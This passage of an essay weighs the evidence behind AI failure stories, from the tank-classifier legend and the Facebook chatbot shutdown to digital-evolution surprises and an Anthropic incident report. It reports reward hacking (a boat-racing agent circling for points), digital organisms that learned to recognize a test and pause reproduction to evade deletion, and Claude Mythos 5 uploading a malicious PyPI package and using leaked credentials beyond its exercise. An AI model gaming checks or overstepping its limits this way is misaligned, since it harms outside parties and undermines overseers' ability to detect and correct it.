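| Answer "tank" if | Tank, cloudy (collected) | Forest, sunny (collected) | Tank, sunny (missing) | Forest, cloudy (missing) |
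|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a tank | Tank | No tank | Tank | No tank |
| it is cloudy | Tank | No tank | No tank | Tank |
| both are true | Tank | No tank | No tank | No tank |
| either is true | Tank | No tank | Tank | Tank |

A thousand more photos of the first two kinds would not eliminate any of these rules. If a third feature, such as the angle of the shadows, also always goes with the tanks, there are eight possible kinds of photo. Six of them are missing, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. Finding out which rule a network will learn takes experiments on real networks, not just a count of the rules that fit.

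Yudkowsky was criticizing a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for machines that would learn to recognize human happiness from faces and voices, and then try to bring it about. Yudkowsky objected that pictures of smiling people would not show whether the machine had learned to recognize happiness or just smiles. A powerful machine that had learned only smiles might fill the world with tiny images of smiling faces.

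Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* accuses Yudkowsky of confusing reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. In a later version of Hibbard's proposal, people would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness by expressing agreement.

This is a fair objection to the comparison with tanks, since the Army's network got no corrections between its training and its failure. But a machine that learns from people's agreement still has to generalize from the cases they have judged, and it might learn only what makes people agree. The risk depends largely on whether people would correct the machine before a mistake did serious damage, and the tank story isn't evidence about that even if it is true.

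### Whether a network needs a human upbringing

The Dreyfus brothers also began with the problem that the same examples can fit more than one rule. They compared it to intelligence test questions that ask people to continue a sequence. For example, 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, by doubling, or with 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable, but a network may give a different one.

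Dreyfus and Dreyfus had made this argument without the tank story in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). They wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections to generalize as people do. To learn from its own experience, it would also need human desires and emotions and a humanlike body that could be injured.

When Dreyfus and Dreyfus told the tank story four years later, they dropped the "perhaps" and added "socialization" to the list of things a network must share with people. In his book of the same year, Hubert Dreyfus concluded only that a network must share "our commonsense understanding of the world."

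Even if the story were true, it would not support either "must." A network's failure shows that its own training was not enough, but it does not show what every successful network needs. Photographing tanks in both kinds of weather would also be a much easier remedy than a human upbringing. The pneumonia networks described earlier had no bodies, yet they did about as well at an unfamiliar hospital once the researchers had balanced the training data. But that was one narrow task, and it does not show that a network can share people's general sense of what is reasonable.

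The brothers had better arguments that don't depend on the story. In 1988 they argued that if a designer avoids bad generalizations by limiting in advance the rules a network can learn, the network will show only the intelligence built into it for one context and will lack the common sense to adapt to others.

The 1992 article points out that two networks trained on the same cases can agree on all of them and still give completely different answers to new ones, because of details such as their starting weights. It suggests that the success stories then circulating came from researchers who had trained many networks and publicized the one that did best on additional test cases. Anyone can check for this by training a network many times and reporting every result.

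### Whether anyone can inspect a network

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur that follows the tank story with the claim that nobody can understand how a network of more than 10 to 20 neurons reaches its results. Fraser put the limit at "a few dozen." The story counts against both claims, because the researchers in it find out what the network learned by looking at the photos, without examining the network's weights.

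The weaker claim that a high score does not show how a network achieved it still holds. The insect photos with bubbles and the horse photos with copyright tags are better evidence for this than the tank story, because researchers traced the networks' scores on those photos to particular cues.

The tank story cannot support any claim about cost. Fraser wrote that the military ended up with a "multi-million dollar" computer for detecting sunshine, and Null and Lobur called the network "very expensive," but neither source cites a budget. The story also can't show how common such failures are, since even if true, it would be only one case.

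### The Facebook story and the quarrel over AI

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were arguing about AI before anyone reported a shutdown of the Facebook chatbots. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, reported on July 26 that Zuckerberg had posted the evening before that he was optimistic about deep learning. Within a week, reporters had linked the chatbots to the argument. Gadgets 360 listed Musk's warning about AI among the highlights of its article on the shutdown. India TV wrote that Facebook "was forced to shut down" the system days after the two men argued.

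Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language* gave the ordinary explanation for the shutdown, that Facebook wanted assistants that could talk to people. It then added an "unspoken bit," that machines which talk and make decisions among themselves without human oversight could lead to "some very dark scenarios indeed." Its example was the film *Alien: Covenant*. The Musk remarks quoted in these reports were older than the shutdown story, so the reporters connected the two themselves.

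Even the most dramatic version of the Facebook story is a poor example of loss of control. In it, the engineers notice something they dislike and switch the chatbots off, and they stay off. The story would support Musk's warning only if the chatbots had resisted correction or carried on after someone tried to stop them, and no report describes that.

The corrections don't support Zuckerberg's optimism either. Facebook stopped the two programs easily, but they could only write messages about books, hats and balls and had no way to resist, so this is little evidence about more capable systems.

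Two narrower arguments still hold, whether or not anyone panicked. The first is that rewarding a program only for its results can change behavior its designers took for granted. The second is that programs that write mainly for each other can become hard for people to follow. The original paper supports the first argument, and the later translation experiments support both.

### Evidence that the stories influenced people

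The evidence for both stories' influence is how often people repeated them. Repetition shows that writers found a story useful, but not that readers believed it or changed their minds about AI.

Counting articles can also exaggerate how many writers judged the story for themselves. Oneindia's *Facebook shuts AI system after chabots create own language* and India TV both cite a Tech Times report, and they contain nearly the same sentence about a language "that only AI systems could understand." Gadgets 360 relied on Tech Times too, so these three articles amount to one source.

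Comparing polls from before and after July 2017 would not separate the effect of the Facebook story from that of Musk's warnings, which the same people were also hearing. A better test would be to randomly assign people to read a shutdown headline, the Facebook researchers' own account from June, or an unrelated article, and then ask them all a few weeks later how likely they think it is that people will lose control of AI.

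There is a little evidence about how the tank story affected researchers. Henderson and Rothe quoted it as a motivation for their program for inspecting classifiers. Thomas Dietterich already knew the story, but that did not prevent the mistake with the insect photos.

### Whether to keep telling the tank story

Fraser said the story's truth "doesn't really matter," which is reasonable if the story is used as a thought experiment. But Fraser also called the difficulty of understanding a trained network the biggest problem behind neural networks, and an invented case is not evidence of how big that problem is.

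Gwern Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a useful fiction. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI risk, which tend to bring up *The Terminator*. He also argues that a myth doesn't show students how common or serious dataset bias is, and gives researchers nothing to test their tools on.

Branwen also fears that the story makes people complacent by portraying neural networks as toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways. Branwen worries more about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network that otherwise works flawlessly, and most about systems trained toward the wrong goal. Better photos can fix a weather detector, but no amount of data can fix a badly chosen reward, and a more capable system will pursue that reward more effectively. In one of Branwen's examples, OpenAI rewarded a program in a boat-racing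 game for hitting targets along the course, and it went in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

The point about evidence is stronger than the point about complacency, because Branwen has no data on how listeners react. The story could just as easily make listeners too suspicious, and Fraser and the textbook writers told it as a reason to trust neural networks less.

Some of the examples Branwen suggests as replacements are no better sourced than the tank story. Three come from the researcher Alex Irpan, who admitted that they were secondhand. Another, attributed only to an online username, is about a NASA program for planning a trip to Mars. The program was supposedly told to get the most days of survival out of limited supplies, and it produced a plan that involved killing two-thirds of the crew.

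### The tank story as an official incident

The AI Incident Database also contains what looks like the same spaceflight story, in a report attached to the tank story. Sean McGregor created the database to do for AI what accident records do for aviation. His paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* defines incidents as failures "experienced in the real world."

The AI Incident Database's *Image Classification of Battle Tanks* describes the tank story as "potentially apocryphal," but its standard form has no way to record that doubt. The form names the US government as the alleged developer, user and victim of the system. It gives the incident date as September 20, 2011, with "No" marked for whether the date is an estimate. Branwen's essay quotes a web comment from the same date, in which Thom Blake called the story "probably apocryphal" and said he had failed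 to track it down. The database seems to have used the date of Blake's comment as the date of the incident.

An automatic classifier also put the entry in the category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values." That category is wrong even if the story is true, because the network did what its training rewarded and had no goal of its own. A researcher counting incidents by category would include this one in the total for conflicting goals.

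The AI Incident Database (2022) named the tank story as a candidate for removal from its list of incidents because the story "may be apocryphal." The editors had already downgraded entries about harms that had only been predicted, and one about deliberately funny Christmas carols. The tank story was still listed as Incident 29 in 2026.

### First-hand accounts from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a source of surprising failures attributed to named researchers. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs with random changes and keeps those that score best or reproduce fastest. People in the field had been passing such stories around by word of mouth, which the organizers considered prone to error and loss. The organizers asked for accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90, and published 32 that they describe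 as first-hand and fact-checked. Everyone who contributed a published account became a co-author.

One of these cases closely resembles the tank story. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects at random every generation so that networks couldn't inherit the answers. The best networks did very well but had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could succeed by eating after poison and refusing after food. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order.

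In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that outpaced its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to recognize them and stop reproducing until the test was over. Ofria then varied the inputs. Some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only part of the time, so an organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by comparing each organism with its ancestors during normal running.

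These accounts come from people who ran the experiments, found the cause and changed the setup. But the organizers call the collection a set of "greatest hits," so it can't show how often such failures happen. Lehman and colleagues believe that badly chosen scoring is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, but they base this on professional judgment, not a count.

### A fuller record of a recent failure

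In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security firm's database.

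In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as a failure of the test setup and accepted that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

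The new analysis included the kind of test that the tank story lacks. Researchers edited the evidence in front of the model, then reran it from a point just before it committed to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, with or without those signs. Only a line stating that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of runs. So the model's stated belief that everything was simulated does not fully explain what it did.

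The report also allows a rough estimate of how often the break-ins occurred. The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have reached the internet, and the search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

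| | Tank story | Food and poison experiment | Claude Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports it | Nobody who claims to have been there | The researchers who ran it | The company that built the model |
| Evidence of the cause | Someone noticed the weather | The networks ignored most inputs, and random order fixed the problem | Reruns with edited evidence |
| Evidence of frequency | None | None | Searches of the company's transcripts |
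| What outsiders can check | Only later retellings | They can repeat the experiment | One published transcript |

This record is more relevant to loss of control than the Facebook story is. The models did not hide what they were doing or pursue goals beyond the exercise, and people could have stopped the runs at any time. But nobody was watching closely enough to know there was anything to stop. Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August.

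Anthropic was still investigating its own product, and relied on other AI models to grade much of the evidence. It did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with METR.
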